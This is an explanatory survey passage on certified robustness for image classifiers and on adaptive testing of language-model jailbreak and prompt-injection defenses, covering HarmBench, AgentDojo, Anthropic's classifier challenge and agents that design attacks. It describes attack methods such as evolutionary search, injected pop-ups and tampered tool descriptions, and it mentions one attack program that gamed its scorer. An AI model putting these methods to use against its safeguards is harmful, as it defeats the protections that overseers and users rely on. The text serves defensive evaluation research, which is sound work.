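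Melis and colleagues also trained two ReLU networks, with the same seven-layer design, that help explain the gap. The "teacher" had ordinary adversarial training. The "student" learned to give adversarial examples the same outputs that the teacher gives unaltered images, and to keep its intervals narrow.

| CIFAR-10 model, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of RobustBench, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
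| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

The student's certified accuracy is about 38 points below the RobustBench leader's score. Nearly 32 of those points separate the leader from the teacher, neither of which has useful proofs. This gap comes from differences such as network size, training data and training methods. Another 5.3 points separate the teacher from the student and are the accuracy lost by training for proofs. Only the last 0.85 points are images that AutoAttack could not break but the verifier could not prove robust.

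The first part of the gap is partly tied to the problem of proof, because interval errors grow with depth and make large networks harder to certify. Some images in the leader's 73.71% may also have adversarial examples that nobody has found. Attacks came within a percentage point of the proven share on the student and the two MNIST networks, but those networks had special training that makes them easier to analyze, so it would be a guess to assume the same closeness for the leader.

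The teacher's certified accuracy is also uncertain. Melis and colleagues put it at about zero because the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. If a quarter of the images were provable in that time, ten failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time. A low certified accuracy does not show that a model is weak. At a budget of 2/255, a rival training method called CC-Dist had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the student's method (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%).

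### Larger networks with built-in limits

SortNet belongs to a family called Lipschitz-bounded networks. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. For ℓ2 changes, this gives a certificate from a single run of the network:

radius = (top logit − second logit) / (L · √2)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.8, the label is safe within a distance of 0.57. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. If each of 20 layers could double a change, the limit would be about a million and the same lead would guarantee almost nothing. Developers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large leads.

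Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a more efficient way to train such layers, which let them build networks with up to two billion parameters. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra synthetic images, has 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Certified accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so it is at most 55.8% at RobustBench's budget of 0.5. The best model in Bunzel's analysis had 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, which is at least 31 points higher.

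The published ImageNet scores use different perturbation budgets. The top model in Bunzel's analysis kept 62.12% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, while Hu and colleagues certified 41.2% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14 and 22.4% at 1. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, far beyond both certified budgets. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports ℓ∞ certificates for ImageNet, but on downscaled images and at a budget of 1/255.

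Hu and colleagues' figures are the highest for Lipschitz-bounded networks in their comparison, but smoothing can do better on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that methods using diffusion models still lead on ImageNet, although its own method is 9 to 12 times faster.

Larger certified models seem to perform better, but they can overfit when the training set is small. Hu and colleagues raised the best Lipschitz-based score on ImageNet from 14.2% to 22.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 1. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, where the larger network overfitted, quadrupling the number of parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a budget of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

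### What a certificate leaves open

Certified accuracy is measured only on the images in the test set. A deployed system can compute a certificate for each new image, but the correct label isn't available, so the certificate shows only that the model gives nearby images the same label. Brau and colleagues point out that a model can be wrong throughout the certified region. The image may also already be an adversarial example, in which case the certificate applies to the label the attack produced. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that outputs one class for everything. Every input can be certified, but the classifier's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only 10%, because that measure also requires the correct label.

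The guarantee also applies only up to the stated budget. If an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, the smoothing radius of 0.64 in the earlier example covers changes of only 2.9 levels per value. Covering an ℓ∞ attack of 8 levels would require a radius of about 1.74. A small rotation can move the image much further.

A theorem about a network does not rule out mistakes in the code that runs it or in the verifier. Cullen and colleagues compare this problem to one in differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data. Researchers found attacks on differential privacy that exploit rounding in computer arithmetic, which the original proofs had left out. Cullen and colleagues recommend shared, open code that outsiders can audit, as the OpenDP project provides for privacy.

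A proof of robustness requires a mathematical definition of the desired property. A limit of 8 levels on each pixel's change is easy to express mathematically, but it is hard to define when a picture still shows a cat. To prove a malware detector robust, its makers would need to define every change that leaves a program harmful. Certificates against small input changes also do not cover an attacker who plants a hidden weakness during training or steals the model.

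### Are proofs the only real certification?

Researchers seek proofs of robustness because earlier defenses have been broken. Hu and colleagues argue that a stronger attack may later break a model that looks robust under today's tests. Only a proof can establish that no permitted attack will succeed, which Carlini and colleagues call a negative goal, and later attacks can't invalidate a correct deterministic proof.

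Cullen and colleagues reply that today's certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. They worry that users will assume the word "guarantee" covers the whole system and neglect other protections. They also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and should be visible only to trusted users. They acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but think the way developers present certificates is likely to make users overconfident.

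Most of this criticism concerns how people use certificates, and the theorems still hold within their stated limits. The more serious practical problem is the accuracy a user gives up to get them. SortNet misclassifies 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the leading empirical defense misclassifies about 6%. Croce and colleagues left lower bounds on robustness out of RobustBench because these bounds often greatly understate it, especially for models not trained for proofs. For ordinary use, someone would have good reason to choose the empirical defense over SortNet and, because it has no proof, to keep testing it.

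The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind language models, multiply parts of the input together, so there is no fixed limit on how fast their outputs can change. Several teams have designed substitutes for these layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional image networks.

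## Adaptive tests of language-model defenses

There are no useful proofs of robustness for large language models, so developers have to judge a defense by testing it against attacks. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that draws out forbidden output, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that the model will read, such as an email, to redirect its actions. Instead of robust accuracy, evaluators usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted goals that the attacker achieves.

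Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers were testing language-model defenses less well than they had tested image defenses a decade earlier. Most developers replayed attack texts that had worked on older models, or briefly ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses to see what such tests had missed.

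### What changes when the input is text

Jailbreaks and prompt injections, unlike altered photographs, have no original to stay close to. The attacker may write anything at any length, and researchers have not agreed on a perturbation budget that separates allowed texts from forbidden ones. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced a widely used test set for prompt injection, suggests adding limits on length or format to represent real attackers better. Without a budget, evaluators can't use some of the checks that work for images, such as enlarging the budget ε to see whether the attack improves.

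Text is also harder to search than images. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't be changed in small steps the way pixel values can, so following the gradient rarely leads to a valid text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, uses the gradient to pick candidate replacement tokens and then tests them. Its standard version makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune 20 tokens. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses the most queries, makes 5,000 per image. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that rewrite the text directly.

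An evaluator scores an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels, but deciding whether a language model's long answer is harmful takes judgment. Evaluators often leave that judgment to another model, which can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attack programs had learned to earn high scores without providing real evidence against the defense, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

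Skilled people regularly find jailbreaks that automated attacks miss, whereas PGD finds adversarial images far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a language-model defense is more like ordinary computer security, where experts design attacks for a particular system, than like testing an image classifier.

### HarmBench and AgentDojo

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests with a common procedure for running and scoring jailbreaks. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced it because earlier studies used different requests and measures, which made their results hard to compare. The first round of tests covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the requests cover topics such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm, and some include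 a realistic backstory. A classifier trained to imitate human judgments labels each response according to whether the model complied.

AgentDojo tests agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a calendar. Its first version had 97 ordinary user tasks and 629 security tests, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains text meant to make the agent send the user's calendar to a stranger. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 such pairs, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and team chat. A program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, for example by looking for the sent email, so the score doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

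The tasks in both sets remain useful for testing new defenses, but the stored attack texts are much less useful. They worked on the models that existed when they were written, and later developers may have trained their models on the same or similar texts. Nasr and colleagues ran one of AgentDojo's stored attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, and it never succeeded. Searching for a new attack for each case succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who added a worthless filter to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the stored attack would therefore have recorded a perfect score.

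The number of attempts matters too, because a model may respond differently each time it reads the same text. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested agents on an extended version of AgentDojo. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, just two tries would have given 82%, so some attacks must have been much more likely to succeed than others.

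Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* describes a plan to update a test set every quarter with attacks from new public contests. Other benchmarks optimize new attacks for each defense.

### Twelve defenses in four families

Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that work in different ways:

| Family | Defenses | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add text that marks trusted content, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers |
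| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know |

Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably changed its behavior. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from planted text.

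All the attacks repeat a cycle of proposing texts, scoring them, selecting the best and using those to guide the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search:

- **Gradient search.** They ran GCG, but only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five attempts per session. After several sessions, training adjusts the attacker model to favor what worked. The model also receives the methods section of the paper that describes the defense.
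- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrites the most promising texts from a growing collection, producing eight new ones at a time. Another model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a simple yes or no would give the search nothing to improve on until its first success. The search stops after 800 queries.
- **Human attackers.** More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The table shows one defense from each family. Its success rates come from 80 AgentDojo cases, and the static attack is one of AgentDojo's stored texts. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the other rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

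| Defense | Family | User tasks completed | Static attack | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 58% | 0% | 89% |

Spotlighting made almost no difference to Gemini, even under the static attack. Nasr and colleagues also report that the static attack succeeded in only 1% of cases against Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, but it succeeded in only 5% without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection came from the model. The search succeeded in 99% of cases against that combination as well.

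PIGuard held up best in the table, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. The 2019 checklist includes reporting clean accuracy to expose losses like this. Nasr and colleagues doubt the filters would keep even this partial benefit if tuned to raise fewer false alarms. They still see some value in filters, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

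MELON gave some protection when the attacker didn't know its design, but very little when the attacker did. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded every time without MELON. With it, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker had no information about the defense and in 95% when the attacker had the paper and the implementation.

Nasr and colleagues tested the jailbreak defenses on HarmBench. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of the requests and GCG on 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100%. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ, and it redirected a model protected by Data Sentinel about as well as an unprotected one.

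The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defenses add no robustness, but the 28-point drop with Spotlighting over 80 cases is larger than chance in the choice of cases would normally produce. Results can also vary considerably between runs of the search, and they ran it only once per case. They expect that several parallel runs would reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, but this would need to be tested.

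They also left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Planted text then can't add an action to the plan, so the attack is bound to fail in most of the 80 cases. These designs work only for some tasks, because an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do. The failures of the twelve tested defenses are not evidence against these designs on the tasks where they do work.

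### The human contest

Contest participants competed for $20,000 in prizes on 40 challenges drawn from AgentDojo. The challenges covered ten models and five defenses. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but nobody told them whether a defense was in place. According to Nasr and colleagues, participants beat every challenge, succeeding 265 times against Spotlighting, 178 times against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 times against MELON.

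Most individual attempts failed, but the failure rate is weak evidence of how strong a defense is. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. This is probably because different people put different amounts of effort into the two challenges, not because the filter helped attackers. The prizes also rewarded shorter versions of a working text, which gave people a reason to keep submitting after their first success. For GPT-5, the success rate rounded to 0.0% both with and without the Protect AI filter. If participants did beat those challenges, more than 2,000 submissions failed for each one that worked.

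Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. But hundreds of people took part, and the search was run only once on each combination. Only three people attempted all 29. One succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is therefore good evidence that a crowd can find attacks that one run of the search misses, but not that a typical person can.

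### Do unlimited attackers matter?

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank defenses. They generally tested each defense on the benchmark its developers had used, so success rates on HarmBench and AgentDojo measure different things. They also assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They consider a defense insecure even if breaking it takes a cluster of processors a full day.

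A company choosing a filter could object that its attackers have limited budgets. A defense that raises the price of an attack from a few dollars to many thousands will deter some of them.

This objection doesn't hold for most of the twelve defenses, because the search rarely needed much computation. When it succeeded on AgentDojo, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which one person with a modest budget could run.

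The objection matters more for systems that are hard to break. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area. It combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks per model.

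| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

This difference is useful to anyone choosing between the models, and simply calling them "breakable" would hide it. But the last two figures come from one search. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, and a team that designed attacks for those two models might break them at a lower cost. The figures also cover only the cost of first finding a universal jailbreak, which others can then copy for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

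Attackers have limited budgets, which is a good reason to report how their success grows with queries, time or money. But those limits don't justify testing with stored attacks, since even an attacker with little money can write a new one.

### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack one of its safeguards for a week. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the safeguard as a pair of filters, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic trained the filters on examples that its model Claude generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic also looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight.

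An earlier bounty program had tested a prototype of the same system.

| | Bounty on the prototype | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline case |

Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days of the public challenge, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. In all, 13,960 people tried the system, spending an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it, and 339 of them passed at least one question. The four who cleared every question were 0.03% of those who tried the system and 1.2% of those who passed at least one question.

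Anthropic took the failed attempts in the bounty program as evidence that the prototype could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but warned that new techniques might still get through. After the public challenge, it concluded that the filters can help reduce the risk, especially when combined with other safeguards. The bounty result was compatible with a modest rate of success. If testers find an average of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours will still pass without any about 5% of the time. The public challenge doesn't prove that the bounty hunters overlooked something, since Anthropic had changed the system in between to refuse fewer harmless requests and use less computation.

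Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and block new techniques. But participants had only one week, a deadline that a real attacker would not have.

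The grader, which was Claude itself, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of all results. It corrected the errors and regraded the work of two participants who had been stuck on the last question.

Programmer Simon Willison criticized the bounty program for counting only universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on some of the questions also exposes a gap. Anthropic's automated test supports his point. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 generated prompts from 86% to 4.4%, but about 440 still worked. The program set the stricter goal because some harmful projects require many correct answers, so one leaked answer may be of little use. Both counts are informative, because the number of universal jailbreaks alone doesn't show whether a system never leaks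 or leaks often but unpredictably.

Some developers run such tests privately. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but requires participants to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Outsiders can't tell how many people have tried and failed unless OpenAI publishes the numbers.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers found weaknesses in every system whose safeguards they examined. UK AISI therefore measures progress by how long its experts need to break a system.

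Xander Davies, who leads the team that carries out these attacks, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart. UK AISI's report gives roughly the same increase, 40-fold, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. The time also depends on the subject, with jailbreaks for biological misuse taking about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

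Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate engineering, because more capable models aren't reliably harder to break. Scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. UK AISI likewise concludes that safeguards are improving at some companies and lagging at others.

The hours are hard to compare across tests or attackers. Davies notes that attack methods improve along with defenses, so seven hours of work by a better-equipped team may represent more than a 40-fold improvement. An amateur might need far longer than either figure. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using its own software to send a system thousands of automated prompts.

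In 2026 UK AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, in six hours, found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version, so there was no independent evidence of whether the updates worked.

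UK AISI has also used public contests, including one run with Gray Swan (2025), a company that organizes them, from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful actions. Although 96.6% of the attempts failed, about 62,000 succeeded, any of which a real attacker could have used.

### What official texts require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't specify whether attacks must adapt to a model's safeguards, how much effort testers must spend or what result counts as a pass. Safety institutes give more detailed guidance, but it is voluntary. UK AISI published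 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025. In May 2025 it added an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. CAISI says evaluations need to be adaptive because a system that blocks known attacks may have other weaknesses. It had not turned this advice into a full standard for agents by January 2026, when it was still asking companies how they measure the security of their agents, according to MeriTalk.

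## Attempts to automate the adaptive attacker

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, which makes scores comparable but fails to break some weak defenses. A standard could instead specify the procedure for finding an attack and let the attack vary with the defense. All developers would work under the same rules and budget, and a program would tailor the attack to each defense, which Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do.

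*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks* (Yao et al., 2021) applies this approach to image defenses. Its program searches over combinations of attack components separately for each defense, whereas AutoAE's ensembles were built on single models and run unchanged on others. Such a search can only combine the components it starts with. Newer programs use language models, which can also write new attack texts and code.

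### Ten attempts against each web-agent defense

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses for agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The attacker adds a pop-up to a web page, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. The pop-up's button downloads a file or opens a page that requests a password or a permission. The wording looks harmless, and a screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. Some agents see only screenshots, while others also receive a list of the page's buttons and input fields.

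Combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes gives 180 pages for each type of agent. The static test uses these pages unchanged. In the adaptive test, a small language model rewrites the pop-up's title, text and button label and chooses the background. It can't change the user's task, the harmful outcome, the button's destination or the text of the page behind the pop-up, and the pop-up has to keep its theme. The model receives a description of the defense at the start and the defense's response after each attempt. It gets at most ten attempts per page, including the original version. The best page's score then comes from three new runs.

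The table shows how often the agent completed the harmful action.

| Defense | How it works | Screenshots only: static | Adaptive | With page elements: static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-2B | Classifies the page as harmful or harmless | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | Measures image statistics and looks for typical phrases | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
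| DeAction | Compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | Shows the agent examples of safe reasoning | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

The adaptive attack succeeded in about 92% of runs for both types of agent, averaged over all the defenses. But the static pages had already averaged 78% and 81%, because most of the defenses barely reacted to them. The high average is therefore a poor measure of how much adapting helps.

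SnapGuard is the clearest example of that value, because it would have looked like a strong defense in a static test. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, which is a poor predictor of whether a page is harmful. The search could change the background and received the measured values after every attempt.

Part of the increase evidently came from the search making the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent, not from evading defenses. Three detectors raised no alarms on the static pages, yet the success rate against them still rose from 89.3% to about 95% for agents with access to page elements. Running the same search on an undefended agent would separate the two effects, but the adaptive results don't include that comparison.

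Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The attack's success rate fell to zero, but the detector now flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. The success rates before retraining match those for the static pages, so they seem not to have run a new search against the retrained detector. If so, the 0% is a static result, like SnapGuard's low rates before the search began.

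### Up to 200 runs against RATION

Developers have also begun to use automated searches on their own defenses. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that limits what an agent can do during a task. Some limits come from the user's request, such as the only address the agent may email. Others, such as the usual number of tool calls, come from records of similar tasks. A monitor checks every proposed action against these limits.

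They tested RATION against two attack searches on telecom tasks from DTap, a set of simulated services for agents. In one search, PAIR, a language model repeatedly revises an attack text. The other is the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used on twelve defenses. Both searches start with a description of RATION and receive the agent's actions and RATION's interventions after each attempt. The user's request and the attacker's goal stay the same. Each search can run the agent up to 200 times per task and stops at its first success.

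Du and colleagues also wrote one attack by hand, using what they knew about RATION, and did not revise it. The table shows attack success rates. For the "no defense" column, they reused the texts tuned against RATION. For the last column, they repeated both searches after adding a safeguard that restores the original descriptions of the agent's tools.

| Attack | No defense | RATION | RATION with the safeguard |
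|---|---|---|---|
| DTap's stored attacks | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten, never revised | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PAIR | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Evolutionary search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The handwritten attack did worse than the stored attacks, although its writers knew the defense. It also did much worse than they did against an agent with no defense, so the text itself was weak. Du and colleagues suggest that the stored attacks did better because DTap's developers had already optimized them against another agent. A developer who ran only the handwritten attack could have reported a 0.6% success rate in an "adaptive" test. Trying an attack on an undefended agent first is an easy way to find out whether it is weak.

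All the successful attacks from the two searches changed a tool's description, which an attacker can't do under RATION's threat model. In one task, the user asked for the total of an internet bill. The attacker added a false billing rule to a tool's description, and the agent reported $80.00 instead of $75.89. RATION didn't block this attack because it checks the agent's actions but not the truth of its answers.

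The 1.2% rate with the safeguard is a strong result after so many attempts, but it covers only telecom, one of DTap's 14 domains. RATION had already let through only 6.4% of the stored attacks there, compared with 16.5% on average and more than a third on coding, legal and medical tasks. An adaptive search in those last three domains could start against a much weaker defense.

Du and colleagues replayed the same texts against seven other defenses and acknowledge that this may understate how vulnerable those defenses are. For example, the evolutionary texts succeeded 14.5% of the time against a defense called Tool Filter and 15.7% of the time against RATION, but nobody had tuned them against Tool Filter.

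### APEX and the problem of small budgets

*APEX* (2026) avoids this problem by running a separate search against each defense it compares. The APEX defense turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions before the agent reads any outside content. It also records where the details of each action may come from, and plants decoy values to detect when the agent has used information it shouldn't.

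Three existing attack programs rewrite the planted instructions, the tool descriptions, or the documents that teach an agent a reusable skill. The user's tasks, the attacker's goals and the scoring stay fixed. On 400 cases with planted instructions, this tuning raised the attack success rate from 41% to 86% with no defense, from 12.5% to 29.5% against MELON, and from 10.75% to 26.25% against CaMeL. Against APEX, the success rate was 0% before and after tuning, on these cases and on four other sets.

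In these searches, the attack program was limited to between three and ten candidates, depending on the test set. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues typically needed more queries than that to succeed on AgentDojo, so a limit this low would have prevented most of its successes. One of APEX's test sets also has only 44 cases. A search with a true success rate of 6% would fail on all 44 about once in 15 tests.

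The paper leaves out one adaptive test, on AgentDojo, because the tuned attack did little better than the original. This is sound, because a search that fails to strengthen the attack is not evidence for the defense. But the failure also shows that the attack program can be weak, which should lower confidence in the 0% success rate it obtained elsewhere.

Tuning can make an attack less effective. Against a defense called StackOne Defender, the success rate fell from 23% to 12% after tuning, partly because the defense began rejecting more of the agent's work. A real attacker would keep the original text, so evaluators should count a case as broken if either the original or the tuned version works, as AutoAttack does when it combines attacks.

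APEX's design is better evidence of its security than these searches are. As with CaMeL, planted text can't add an action to the list if the list is correct and the monitor enforces it. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can still cause harm through actions the user permitted. For example, a user may ask the agent to answer an email in which the attacker has put false statements.

### Can an agent break a defense from its code?

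The searches described so far change the wording or appearance of an attack. To break an image defense, an attacker usually has to read someone else's code and write a new program. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both this benchmark and the 2020 paper that said adaptive attacks could not be automated.

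The benchmark has 75 implementations of image defenses: 51 are real research code, and 24 come from a self-study course whose developers rewrote published defenses to be as simple as possible. The agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual perturbation budget. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

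The first two rows below are from March 2025, and the last two are from the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at ICML later that year.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. Scores on the exercises, which use tidy code, are therefore poor predictors of how an agent will do on real code.

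Carlini and colleagues split each attack into four steps, which shows where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a form it could attack. It obtained gradients for 22 of them, made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures happened before it had a gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Of the other 35 defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11, or 31%.

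The later failures are more relevant to whether a program can replace an expert. In one case, the agent invented a gradient for an operation that had none, but it returned only the sum of the pixels, which gave PGD no useful direction. When masked gradients made PGD fail, the agent never found a fix. Giving a model the published attack on a defense did not help significantly either.

Some of the surviving defenses may be sound, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so this benchmark would count it as unbroken. The scores also come from models released by mid-2025, and newer agents may do better. An attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so an agent that broke one defense in five was already cheap enough to try on every new one.

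### Agents that design attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that writes and improves algorithms for searching for attack texts, rather than writing the texts itself or studying a particular defense's code. The agent starts with code and results for more than 30 existing algorithms, most of them descendants of GCG. It then proposes a new algorithm, tests it within a fixed amount of computation, reads the result and tries again, usually for about 100 rounds.

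One target was an OpenAI model that other systems use to filter harmful messages. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best algorithms from two independent runs got 75% and 80% of these requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm. The existing algorithms appear not to have been tuned for this model, which may account for part of the difference.

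The second experiment had a stronger comparison. Agents developed algorithms on three unrelated models, trying to make each one output random text. The researchers then used the algorithms against MetaSecAlign, the retrained model that Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. On 50 held-out instructions, the best algorithms made the model output the attacker's chosen word every time. The best existing algorithm succeeded on 82%, even after 100 trials of tuning with a standard program.

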